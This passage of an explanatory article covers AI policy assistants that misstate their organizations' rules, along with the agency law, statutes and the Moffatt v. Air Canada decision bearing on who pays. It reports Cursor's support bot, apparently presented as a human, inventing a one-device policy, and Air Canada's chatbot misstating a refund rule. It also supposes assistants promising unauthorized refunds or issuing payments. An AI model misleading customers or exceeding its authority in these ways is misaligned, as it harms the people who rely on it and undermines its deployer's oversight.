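# When AI assistants misstate an organization's own rules, and who bears the error

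## How an assistant comes to misstate its organization's rules

A policy assistant is an AI system that answers questions or carries out requests based on an organization's own rules. Airlines, shops, banks and public offices use these assistants on their websites and for support email, where people ask about refunds, fees, eligibility and deadlines. Employers also use them internally. At the company behind the AI code editor Cursor, an in-house assistant handled 80% of employees' support tickets, according to the chief executive, Michael Truell (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*).

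The deployer is the organization that offers the assistant to users, and the supplier is the company that provides the model or the assistant software. The policy corpus is the set of documents that the deployer treats as the authoritative statement of its rules, which might include terms and conditions, help pages, fee tables and internal staff procedures. A misstatement is an answer that says something about the rules that the policy corpus does not support, or that omits a condition that changes the outcome, even if every sentence in the answer is true.

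People act on these answers by booking a ticket, letting a deadline pass or canceling a subscription. They have little reason to be suspicious because, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) points out, an invented policy looks real when it comes through a company's own support channel.

### From the question to the reply

Many policy assistants use retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a document collection for relevant passages and gives them to a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce likely continuations), which writes an answer from them. The search is needed because the model's training data probably doesn't include a shop's internal returns procedure and can't include a fee change made last Tuesday. It also lets the deployer change a rule by editing a document, without retraining anything.

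Suppose a shop lets customers return unopened goods for a refund within 30 days of delivery, provided they request a return number before posting the parcel. Clearance goods qualify only for store credit. A customer writes that she received an $80 lamp three weeks ago, hasn't opened it and would like her money back. She bought it in the clearance sale but doesn't mention this because she doesn't know it matters. The right answer is that she can have store credit if she first gets a return number. The assistant has to look up her order or ask her about it to give that answer, because her message doesn't say that the lamp was on clearance.

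The software then searches the organization's policies, which it has usually cut into short passages in advance. In dense retrieval, an embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the customer's question in the same way, and the search returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Sparse retrieval uses a formula such as BM25 to rank passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. Some assistants instead run search commands over the files, open whatever looks promising and search again.

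Errors can enter at this point. The policy documents may contradict each other or be out of date. Suppose last year's help article, with a 14-day limit, is still online and the search returns it. The model then tells the customer she is a week too late, accurately repeating a source that is wrong. The search may also miss the right passage. The customer wrote "money back", but the clearance rule is in a document about promotional pricing that never uses those words. Dense retrieval should handle this better than word matching, but the general returns page is an even closer match and may push the clearance rule out of the results.

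The software then combines the retrieved passages, the conversation so far and the deployer's instructions (typically something like "answer only from the passages below"), and the model writes its answer. The instructions make the answer more likely to agree with the passages but don't guarantee it, so the model can go wrong in several ways even when it has been given the right text.

It can misread the passage. The 30 days run from delivery, say, and the answer counts them from the day of the order.

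An assistant can fill a gap in the organization's policies with an invented rule. For example, a customer asks who pays the return postage, the policy documents contain nothing about it, and the assistant replies that there is a flat fee of $6. PYMNTS calls this a confabulation and reserves "hallucination" for false outputs such as a made-up citation or a wrong number, though many writers use "hallucination" for both.

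It can drop a condition. The reply explains the refund rule correctly and leaves out the return number, and the warehouse refuses the parcel.

An assistant can apply a correct rule to the wrong case, for example by quoting the ordinary refund rule word for word to someone with a clearance lamp. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gives a banking example. A customer who has lost a wallet asks the assistant to freeze a card, but the rules for that card, combined with the customer's transaction history, require the assistant to cancel it instead. An assistant that looks up how to freeze the card and does so has applied a real procedure to a case that the procedure doesn't cover.

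The assistant can also promise something that no rule allows. Suppose the customer complains, and the assistant promises her a full cash refund as a one-time exception. If it can only write messages, she is left with an empty promise, but if it can also issue payments, the shop may lose $80 before anyone on the staff has read the conversation.

Many assistants add a citation, usually a link to the passage a sentence is based on. But a sentence about refunds may link to the delivery page, which looks reassuring but doesn't support the claim. Some deployers also use a second model or a fixed program to compare the draft answer with the retrieved passages and block whatever they don't support. Such a check should catch the invented postage fee, but it will miss the 14-day limit because the outdated article supports it.

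The last step is to send the reply or make a handoff, which means passing the conversation to a human. The assistant errs here if it answers when the rules don't cover the question or the case is unusual. Getting a handoff can take persistence. In *Are the email addresses published by Cursor not manually processed?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a customer complains that every address replies with AI. The customer is advised to ask explicitly for human review, which "may take a few replies".

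Shi and colleagues tested separately how well assistants find rules and how well they apply them. They built a simulated bank with 698 documents and 97 customer-service tasks, each of which required about 19 documents on average. A task counted as complete only if the bank's database ended up in the correct state. When assistants had to search for the documents themselves, the best one, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, completed 25.52% of the tasks. The researchers then gave the models exactly the documents each task required, which two reviewers had confirmed were sufficient. The best score rose to 39.69%, with Anthropic's Claude-4.5-Opus, so roughly six in ten tasks still failed even when the model had every rule it needed.

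The two top scores belong to different models, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of how much having to search lowers performance. The models are also about a year old, and current ones would probably do better. The tasks are demanding, averaging nine or ten actions each, and a botched account update is a different kind of error from a wrong statement about a fee. But the test was easier than real life in one respect. The researchers generated their documents from a single structured database so that the documents would agree with one another, and few organizations have help pages that consistent.

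### The one-device rule at Cursor

One of the best-known misstatements came from Cursor, an editor developed by the startup Anysphere. The editor has been called Grok Build since the end of November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). In April 2025, Anysphere was growing very fast, with $100 million in annual revenue and reported talks about a valuation of nearly $10 billion.

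That month, customers found that Cursor logged them out when they switched devices. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that they wrote to customer support and got an emailed answer from "Sam", who said the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to the email, which eWeek quoted from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". That is a serious restriction for a programmer with a desktop at work and a laptop at home.

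Sam was a bot, and the customers didn't know it. The supposed policy spread quickly on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where people called it "asinine" and announced that they were cancelling. It is unclear how many did. Goldman mentions reports of cancellations without giving a number, and eWeek writes of threats to cancel. Some of the anger was as much about the bot seeming to be a person as about the rule.

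Truell, a cofounder and the chief executive, then answered on Reddit, "Hey! We have no such policy." He attributed the email to an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and the logouts to a software bug that the company was investigating. He apologized for the confusion, and the company issued refunds.

In the Cursor forum thread *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, a reply in the company's voice blames the logouts on unintended side effects of a recent change and promises a fix within 24 hours. One user there traced the problem to particular versions of the program, in which a single login opened more than ten sessions and pushed out the earlier ones. A support bot could easily go wrong here. Customers were asking why they had been logged out, the cause was a bug probably too new to be in any help document, and companies often explain logouts by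 citing a security rule. The bot seems to have filled the gap with an invented rule, and most retellings treat the incident that way.

But the same forum reply also says it is "true you can only use Cursor on one machine at a time", which is hard to reconcile with "no such policy". Other threads state the rule differently. In *2nd Computer on PRO license?*, one reply says a second computer is fine and mentions a limit on simultaneous logins, though the writer doesn't believe the limit is "explicitly written anywhere". The same thread later gives a maximum of three devices. *Clarification on Device Usage Limits for Cursor Pro Account* puts the number at "at least 2/3 devices" and warns that simultaneous use might get the account restricted. In *macOs with virtualized Fedora*, a user called v-machine asked what the policy was and was told that Cursor could be on several machines but that the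 account should be in use on only one at a time.

The bot's email was still wrong, because one machine at a time is a much milder rule than one device per subscription, but this evidence makes the cause of the error harder to identify. The bot may have garbled a real but unwritten restriction if it had access to replies like these; otherwise, it made one up. Only a record of the passages it retrieved could show which happened. The deeper problem is that Cursor seems to have had no authoritative text on the point, and without one even a human agent has to improvise.

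### Faithfulness, correctness and citation support

People who evaluate assistants distinguish between different ways an answer can be wrong. They first break the answer into claims, each a single checkable statement. Faithfulness is the share of those claims that the supplied documents support. Correctness is whether the answer states the rule that applies to the person's case. Citation support is whether a cited passage backs the claim it is attached to.

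An answer can easily have some of these qualities without the others. If the assistant tells the lamp customer that she had 14 days and links to last year's help article, the answer is fully faithful and its citation is sound, but it is incorrect. If the search returns nothing useful, the model might still write that she can have store credit if she gets a return number first, because it has seen many shops with rules of that kind. That answer is correct but has a faithfulness of zero, and the model's next guess may be wrong. An answer can also be faithful and correct but link to the delivery page, which leaves the customer with nothing to show if a clerk later disagrees.

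Faithfulness measures only the claims an answer contains, so a reply that omits the return number can still score 100%. A deployer who tracks only faithfulness will never see the omission in the figures, and the customer will discover it when returning the item to the warehouse.

### Who might bear the loss

Suppose the assistant promised the lamp customer a cash refund, but after she pays to post the lamp back, the shop offers her store credit. One of four parties will end up worse off.

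The misled person bears the loss by default, since the shop has both the lamp and the money and she would have to start any dispute. The deployer bears it if it honors the wrong answer, or if a court or tribunal makes it pay, as in the 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. PYMNTS describes the trend as courts, regulators and insurers "sending businesses the bill". That may be true of the disputes that reach them, but many people will not go to a tribunal over $80. Deployers can also lose money without a legal claim, as Anysphere did when it paid refunds and lost customers.

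The supplier of the language model is easy to overlook. *Incident 1039*, the entry for the Cursor affair in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, lists Anysphere as the deployer and names software developers and small businesses among those harmed. It lists the bot's developers as Anysphere and an "unknown" maker of the language model. Customers will often not know whose model wrote the email they received and have no contract with the company that made it. The deployer normally does have a contract with its supplier, and the terms largely determine whether it can pass on any of the loss. An insurer pays only if one of the other parties bought cover beforehand and the policy covers a wrong answer from a machine.

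## Whether the assistant's words count as the organization's

A deployer that doesn't want to honor an assistant's wrong answer can argue that the answer wasn't its own. Organizations have long tried this with human representatives. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), they typically argue either that the person who spoke was never their agent or that the agent went beyond the limits of the job.

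Agency law is the body of rules for settling these disputes. It covers a principal, who wants something done, an agent, who does it on the principal's behalf, and a third party, who deals with the agent. A program that the software industry calls an "AI agent" isn't necessarily an agent in this legal sense. American courts often take their definitions from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), in which a private body of judges, lawyers and professors summarizes judge-made law. Courts can depart from it because it isn't a statute.

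For example, a shop might refund unopened goods within 30 days of delivery. On day 40 a customer asks whether he can still return an unopened $60 kettle, and a clerk replies, "Yes, send it back this week and we'll refund you." He pays $9 to post it. The shop then refuses the refund because he was ten days late.

### The same promise from a clerk and an assistant

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, the clerk has actual authority if she reasonably believes, based on the shop's words and conduct toward her, that the shop wants her to act as she does. A clerk who has read "30 days, no exceptions" has no actual authority to promise a refund on day 40. But if the binder on her desk still contains last year's 60-day rule, her belief may well be reasonable, in which case the promise counts as the shop's.

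Vague instructions widen this authority. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a boss who tells an employee to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. The employee probably has authority to spend $150 on FedEx, even though the post office charges $75, because the boss left the method open.

The test is hard to apply to an assistant because it depends on what the speaker reasonably believes, and it's unclear whether a language model believes anything in the relevant sense. The nearest substitute is the policy corpus and written instructions that the deployer supplied. If the corpus still contains the 60-day article, the shop has little ground to complain that the assistant repeated it. If the instructions include something like "do what it takes to keep the customer happy", the shop has left the assistant the same sort of latitude as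 the boss with the document did. An assistant that had the right article and clear instructions, and promised the refund anyway, had no actual authority on any reading.

That usually doesn't defeat the customer's case, because he can rely on apparent authority instead. An agent has this power to bind an organization when the organization led others to reasonably believe the agent had it. Under section 2.03, the customer's belief must be reasonable and "traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning what the shop itself said or did, so what it told the clerk in private doesn't matter.

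In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, a 1917 case recounted in DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, Edison's record company hired singers for recitals that compared their live voices with its recordings. The company had told its representative to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue, but he hired the singers on the ordinary terms, without that condition. The singers had no way of knowing about the limit, and the court held the company to what he had promised. An instruction in an assistant's setup that customers cannot read is the same kind of limit.

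DeMott pairs this with a case that had the opposite outcome. A man with a Recovery Express email address bought scrap railcars from CSX Transportation, and his check for $115,757.36 bounced. CSX tried to make Recovery Express pay, but the court refused. Unlike a job title, an email address gives outsiders no information about what its holder is authorized to do, and the court reasoned that if an address were enough, even the night watchman could commit a company to the same contracts as its president.

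The clerk at the returns desk is much closer to Edison's representative than to the man with the email address, and so is an assistant that the shop puts on its returns page under the heading "Ask us about refunds". If the shop had introduced the assistant only as a guide to choosing kettles, the customer would have a weaker argument.

The assistant's own assurances don't help the customer. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". The assistant may well write "I'm authorized to make an exception for you" if a customer pushes, but that sentence doesn't establish apparent agency unless the shop did something to make it believable.

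Two further rules matter to a deployer that has discovered a problem. Under section 3.11, taking away an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end its apparent authority. A shop that rewrites only the assistant's instructions, for example, has changed nothing that a customer can see. Under section 2.05, an organization that never held anyone out as its agent can still be liable if it knew that people believed someone was acting for it and might act on that belief, but took no reasonable steps to correct them. Michael Truell's public denial on Reddit of the one-device rule at Cursor would probably count as such a step, at least for customers who saw it.

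An organization can ratify an unauthorized act afterward by accepting it as its own, knowing the important facts. The law then treats the act as if the agent had had authority all along. If the shop's manager reads the clerk's message and writes back "we'll stand by that", the shop has ratified the promise. With an assistant, the manager's reply has the same practical effect, though a strict lawyer might call it a fresh promise from the shop, since there was no other person's act to ratify. Desai and Riedl mention a business owner who used AI tools for customer service and honored the wrong prices the software had quoted to customers. An owner can do this purely for goodwill, but a shop that regularly honors its assistant's exceptions also gives customers reason to believe the next one.

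Besides any claim that the shop broke a promise, the customer may have a claim in tort, the part of the law that deals with wrongs other than broken contracts. The most likely is negligent misrepresentation, which is a wrong statement, made without reasonable care, that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. Section 7.07 makes an employer liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment, which includes any work the employer assigned. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Answering refund questions is the clerk's assigned work, so if she was careless, the shop is liable, however well it chose and trained her. The shop would escape liability only if she had been pursuing an independent course of conduct that served no purpose of the shop's.

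Section 7.07 doesn't fit an AI assistant well. It defines an employee as a kind of agent and makes the employer liable only if the employee committed a tort. Software can't commit a tort because it has no legal duties to breach.

Section 7.08 covers agents who aren't employees, such as the staff of an outside call center. It seems well suited to misstatements, since it applies to torts committed "in dealing or communicating with a third party" where the agent's apparent authority made the tort possible or helped to conceal it. But it mentions only an agent, whereas section 2.03 covers "an agent or other actor", which might include software.

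The Connecticut Supreme Court quoted both sections in *Cefaratti v. Aranow* (2016) and treated them as parts of one doctrine. A patient had sued a hospital over an operation by a surgeon who wasn't its employee. The court rejected the hospital's objection that it would be unfair to hold it liable for someone it didn't control. It held that a patient can recover from a hospital if she chose the hospital because of how it presented itself and let it pick the doctor. This patient had picked the surgeon herself after her own research, so she had to show that she would have refused the operation if she had known he didn't work for the hospital. The reasoning carries over easily to the kettle, because the customer chose the shop and the shop chose what would answer him. But *Cefaratti* was about a human surgeon who could himself be negligent, and it is the law of one state.

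### Tool, agent or neither

In a comment to section 1.04, which defines a "person", the Restatement's drafters wrote that software can be neither a principal nor an agent, and they classed programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Powell explains the reasoning in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. An agent has to be a person, meaning anything that can hold rights and owe duties. That includes companies and governments but excludes objects and animals. The drafters' notes cite a robbery case in which a court treated a dog as a dangerous weapon.

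On this account the assistant is equipment, and what it writes is the shop's own statement. Shortly before the Restatement appeared, DeMott compared a program to a typewriter or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions, even in a way its designer never anticipated, the user bears the consequences, as with any other machine.

Powell objects that the drafters had in mind simple programs that follow fixed steps in a predictable setting, and points out that they limited their classification to programs "at present". A modern assistant that composes a new answer to each question is certainly very different from a fax machine. Powell proposes recognizing autonomous systems as legal persons for the purposes of agency law. Desai and Riedl think this would be dangerous, since personhood could bring rights and shields against liability and leave nobody accountable. Personhood also seems unnecessary,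 because Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can attribute an AI system's conduct to people and companies without giving the system any legal status.

In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. The essay was a response to a German ruling that held Google liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries (Willison, 2026). Schneier and Sanders reason that a company that hired human writers would be liable for inaccuracies in their summaries, and a company whose human representative signed contracts in its name would be bound by them. They argue that exempting software would give companies a reason to replace people with it just to avoid responsibility. They accept that full liability may make some AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable,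 and don't object to that outcome.

This is a good argument against excusing deployers, but a weaker one for calling the assistant an agent, since a company is also responsible for what it prints with its own equipment. Schneier and Sanders are attacking the excuse that the AI was faulty, which the tool account also rejects.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, also use the word "agent", but they address a different problem, which is that many legal rules depend on what someone intended. Fraud, for example, generally requires a speaker who knows the statement is false or doesn't care whether it's true. An assistant doesn't have intentions in the way that humans do, and the shop's managers never saw the message, so such a rule may apply to nobody. Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable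 person would have done, regardless of anyone's state of mind. They stress that the people and companies that design, deploy and use the program are responsible, not the program itself.

Desai and Riedl object that Ayres and Balkin still treat software too much like a person, by requiring it to behave reasonably and presuming that it intends the foreseeable results of its actions. They admit that Ayres and Balkin end with the right question, which is who should be responsible for the use of AI.

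On a third account, agency law has no simple analogue for an AI system. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds agency law useful for describing what can go wrong: the agent knows things the principal doesn't, has discretion, and may not be loyal. The usual remedies for human agents are incentives, monitoring and the threat of enforcement. Kolt doubts these will work on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no human agent could match, and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure.

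Desai and Riedl agree that agency law applies only by analogy. Software can't consent to a relationship and isn't deterred by the prospect of losing its job or paying damages. But they are more optimistic than Kolt about controlling software, because programs depend on other programs to get anything done. A shop can restrain an assistant more easily than a clerk, for example, because the assistant can issue a refund only by sending a request to the payment system, which the shop can set to reject any order more than 30 days old.

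They have a point about payments, but the customer went to the post office because of what the assistant wrote, and a payment system can't stop the assistant from writing something.

Their other criticism, which matters more here, is that Kolt writes mainly about harm to the principal and neglects the third party. If principals could choose which of their agents' acts to recognize, they would keep the profitable deals and disown the rest, and nobody could safely deal with an agent. The shop would keep every sale its assistant made and disown every refund it promised. Dalley bases the theory in *A Theory of Agency Law* on this concern, arguing that agency law lets people act through others but stops them from escaping the consequences of doing so.

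Contract statutes mostly follow the tool account. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means of acting or responding "without review or action by an individual". DeMott notes that the official commentary calls it a machine and a tool of the person who uses it. Under section 14, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person or another electronic agent, even if no human was aware of it. So the shop can't get out of a sale just because no employee saw the order. Section 14 leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, which also decides whether a promise made after the sale, like the one about the kettle, is enforceable.

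### Where the choice could change the result

For most wrong answers, it makes little difference whether a court treats the assistant as an agent or a tool. Suppose the shop's hidden instructions forbid refunds after 30 days and the assistant promises one anyway. If the assistant is an agent, the customer can rely on apparent authority, as Edison's singers did. If it's a tool, the shop has made the promise itself, through faulty equipment. DeMott adds that a malfunctioning program isn't like an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for independent conduct for which the employer isn't liable. If anything, the tool account is slightly worse for the deployer, which can no longer argue that the speaker exceeded its authority.

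The accounts also agree that a customer who has good reason to doubt the answer can't hold the shop to it. Suppose a customer spends an hour coaxing the assistant into promising him $6,000 for his $60 kettle. He can't reasonably believe the shop authorized that, so apparent authority fails. On the tool account, the promise counts as the shop's own, but contract law doesn't let people enforce an offer they knew or should have known was a mistake, and negligent misrepresentation requires reasonable reliance.

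Rules about knowledge and intention are less settled. According to Blycha and colleagues, the court in *Quoine v. B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore decision about automated trading, held a company to the results of the algorithm it had deployed, whether or not any human had foreseen the particular trades. A dissenting judge called it a fiction to attribute the programmer's intention to the algorithm at the moment it acted. Blycha and colleagues think that objection gets stronger the further software departs from what its operators had in mind.

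The difference between treating the assistant as a tool and treating it as a clerk is clearest when the deployer has been careful. Suppose the shop tested its assistant thoroughly, kept its documents up to date and corrected errors quickly, but the assistant still told one customer in ten thousand the wrong deadline. The kettle customer sues for negligent misrepresentation to recover his $9 postage. If the law treats the assistant as a tool, he has to show that the shop was careless, and perhaps it wasn't. If the law treats it like a clerk, the question is whether a clerk who gave that answer with the right policy in front of her would have been careless. She probably would have been, and the shop would then be liable however much testing it had done.

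Ayres and Balkin's objective standards could support either result, depending on whether the court imagines a reasonable clerk or a reasonable deployer. Their copyright proposal suggests the deployer, because it would excuse an AI company that has put enough effort into reducing the risk of infringement. If the same rule applied to wrong answers, the careful shop's customer would bear his own loss. Schneier and Sanders's comparison with human writers favors the customer.

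Their argument seems stronger for everyday questions about fees and refunds. A customer who has lost $9 can't find out how a shop tested its software, let alone pay an expert to criticize the tests. The rule also isn't unfair to careful deployers, because an organization whose assistant makes fewer careless mistakes than its clerks did will pay for fewer of them than before. The case for excusing careful deployers is stronger where a single error could be ruinous, or where liability would lead an organization to withdraw a service that mostly helps people.

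The dispute matters only for legal claims that depend on fault. A court enforcing a contract doesn't normally ask whether the shop was careful. But an assistant always differs from a clerk in having no money. A customer could in principle sue the clerk as well as the employer, and the employer can sometimes recover its loss from the clerk. When an assistant causes the loss, the deployer can only try to recover it from its supplier or an insurer.

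### Laws against blaming the AI

In 2024, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and lost. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the case in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) and knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this kind of defense. The California Legislature banned the defense anyway, to stop anyone from trying it. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. The law applies to suppliers as well as deployers, and its definition of AI covers any assistant that works out its own answers.

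The defendant keeps its other defenses. It can offer evidence about causation, for instance that the customer would have posted the kettle back whatever the assistant told him. It can also argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable, or show that someone else, such as the supplier or the customer, was partly or wholly at fault. These exceptions closely match an objection from the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which feared that an earlier version would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved.

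Foreseeability may cause trouble, because the defense that nobody could have predicted the model's words is close to the defense that the model acted by itself. Blycha and colleagues offer one way to separate the two. They argue that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. Everyone who deploys a policy assistant now knows that it will sometimes state a rule wrongly, so on this view a shop can't defend itself by showing that it didn't expect this particular sentence about kettles.

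Under the bill, a plaintiff still has to prove every element of an existing legal claim, as the committee's staff pointed out. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a supporter of the bill, said that it would have preferred a proper liability regime for AI and that the bill didn't create one.

Utah's rule is narrower. Under section 13-77-102 of the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as amended in 2026, it is no defense that generative AI made the unlawful statement, carried out the unlawful act or played a part in the violation. This applies only to statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection administers and enforces. If the shop's refund promise broke one of those statutes, the shop couldn't blame the assistant, but the section wouldn't apply in an ordinary suit for negligent misrepresentation. The definition of generative AI is also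 limited to systems with "non-scripted outputs", which excludes a chatbot that picks from prewritten replies.

The chapter allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can order a violator to give up money for payment to injured people. These penalties apply to violations of the chapter's own requirements, such as the duty to disclose that a customer is talking to AI if the customer clearly asks, and the division has to bring the case. Section 13-77-102 only removes a defense, and the chapter leaves people's other legal remedies unchanged.

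The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published on March 9, that they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does". This holds even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA warns against misleading customers by leaving things out as well as by stating them wrongly, so an assistant that didn't mention the return number could put the shop in breach of consumer law. One of the CMA's examples is an assistant that fails to apply a shop's extended returns period when deciding on refunds. This error is the reverse of the one in the kettle case and probably more worrying, because a customer who is wrongly refused may simply give up.

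The authorities can fine a business that breaks consumer law up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and may make it compensate the people affected. The guidance adds nothing to these powers, which come from existing legislation. It also doesn't fully settle whether a business is liable for an AI agent's errors if it took care in deploying the agent. The comparison with employees suggests that the business is liable even if it tested the agent well. But the CMA also tells businesses that they may break the law if they fail to take appropriate steps to train an agent, which sounds more like a standard based on the business's own care.

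None of the three measures creates a new right to compensation. A customer in Sacramento, Salt Lake City or Leeds who wants his $9 back still has to prove a claim under law that predates all three, whether in contract, in tort or under a consumer statute.

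## When a misled customer can recover, and what warnings change

Jake Moffatt is the best-known customer to have won a claim of this kind. Moffatt bought two plane tickets after Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer about refunds, and the airline had to pay back part of the price. Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) from written evidence.

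### The answer and the page behind the link

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that customers who had to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by sending a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

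The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to another page of the airline's site, which gave the opposite rule. According to that page, the bereavement policy doesn't cover requests made after the trip.

Moffatt bought a ticket for the next day and, on November 16, a ticket home for November 18. Moffatt first requested a refund on November 17 and exchanged emails with the airline until February, when Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. But the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

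Moffatt made the first request a day before the flight home, so the request for that ticket may have been on time even under the rule on the linked page. Rivers didn't discuss this.

### The five elements

Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the phrase "negligent misrepresentation", but Rivers read the complaint as alleging it. To win such a claim, a customer has to prove five things on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each is more likely than not to be true.

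The company must owe the customer a duty of care. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt this duty because it was selling him a service. The duty was to take reasonable care that what it told customers was accurate and not misleading.

The statement must also be untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own employee had conceded that it was.

The company must also have been negligent. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. This is the tool account of an assistant, though he cited no agency law for it. He also found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care, noting that it hadn't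 explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. These are good reasons to reject the airline's excuse, but they don't establish what a careful airline would have done differently.

To recover, the customer must have reasonably relied on the statement. Rivers accepted that Moffatt had, because the site did not indicate which part of it customers should believe.

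Finally, the reliance must have caused a loss. Moffatt said they wouldn't have flown at the last minute if they had known they would have to pay the full fare. Rivers believed this because Moffatt had looked into bereavement fares before booking and then pursued the refund for months.

### How the tribunal reached $650.88

The figure for the reduced fare came from an Air Canada representative, who told Moffatt by phone on the day of the death that each flight would cost about $380 (all amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars). Air Canada knew its own fares but produced no evidence of them, so Rivers inferred that the true figure wouldn't have helped the airline and accepted $380. He then added the charges and taxes that Moffatt would have paid in any case.

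| Ticket | Fare | Fixed charges | Tax | Total in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver to Toronto, as paid | $695.00 | $62.12 | $37.86 | $794.98 |
| Toronto to Vancouver, as paid | $681.00 | $67.12 | $97.26 | $845.38 |
| Vancouver to Toronto, reduced | $380.00 | $62.12 | $22.11 | $474.23 |
| Toronto to Vancouver, reduced | $380.00 | $67.12 | $58.13 | $505.25 |

The tribunal found that Moffatt paid $1,630.36 and should have paid $979.48, so it set damages at $650.88. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total order to $812.02. Air Canada wanted credit for a $200 coupon it had offered, but the tribunal refused because Moffatt hadn't accepted the coupon.

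Two of these sums are wrong by $10. The tickets as paid add up to $1,640.36, and the reduced ticket to Toronto comes to $464.23, so the damages should have been $670.88. Moffatt had subtracted $760 from the price paid and got $880.36, which Rivers wrongly corrected to $870.36.

### Paying for reliance and enforcing a promise

Damages for negligent misrepresentation are meant to put customers in the position they would have been in if nobody had misled them, while enforcing a promise gives them what they would have had if the company had kept it. Rivers applied the misrepresentation rule, but he awarded what it would have cost Air Canada to honor the chatbot's 90-day term.

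Whether that was right depends on what Moffatt would have done with a correct answer. Rivers accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at full fare. If the alternative was staying home, Moffatt would have kept the $1,630.36 but missed the trip, so the loss is the price minus whatever the trip was worth. Rivers wrote that the usual measure is the price paid minus the market value, and he took the reduced fare as the market value. That seems odd, because the market value of a last-minute seat was presumably close to what Moffatt paid, which would mean little or no loss.

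The award is easier to defend on a ground that Rivers didn't spell out. Air Canada offered bereavement fares to people who asked before flying. If the chatbot had answered correctly, Moffatt, who was already looking for the discount, would very probably have done so and paid $979.48. The wrong answer therefore cost Moffatt $650.88. The two measures agree because the discount existed and the chatbot was wrong only about when to apply for it.

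A claim for misrepresentation and a claim to enforce the promise are worth different amounts when the assistant invents the benefit itself. Take the customer who paid $9 to post back his $60 kettle after the assistant wrongly promised him a late refund. If the assistant had answered correctly, he would have had no refund, but he would have kept the kettle and saved the postage. A claim for misrepresentation is therefore worth $9 and the return of his kettle. If he could enforce the promise, he would get $60.

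Enforcing it would be difficult, because courts in common-law countries such as Canada, England and the United States generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return for it, and he had bought the kettle weeks earlier. A customer who asks about returns before buying, and buys because of the answer, has a stronger case because the answer may have become part of the deal. Moffatt asked before buying, so he might have argued this, though the airline would have replied that its written conditions governed the contract.

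So the amount an assistant falsely promises can be a poor guide to what the error will cost the deployer. If an assistant wrongly tells someone that he qualifies for a $5,000 grant, he may be disappointed but lose no money, or he may lose much more than $5,000 if he has signed a lease because of it.

### How much weight the decision can bear

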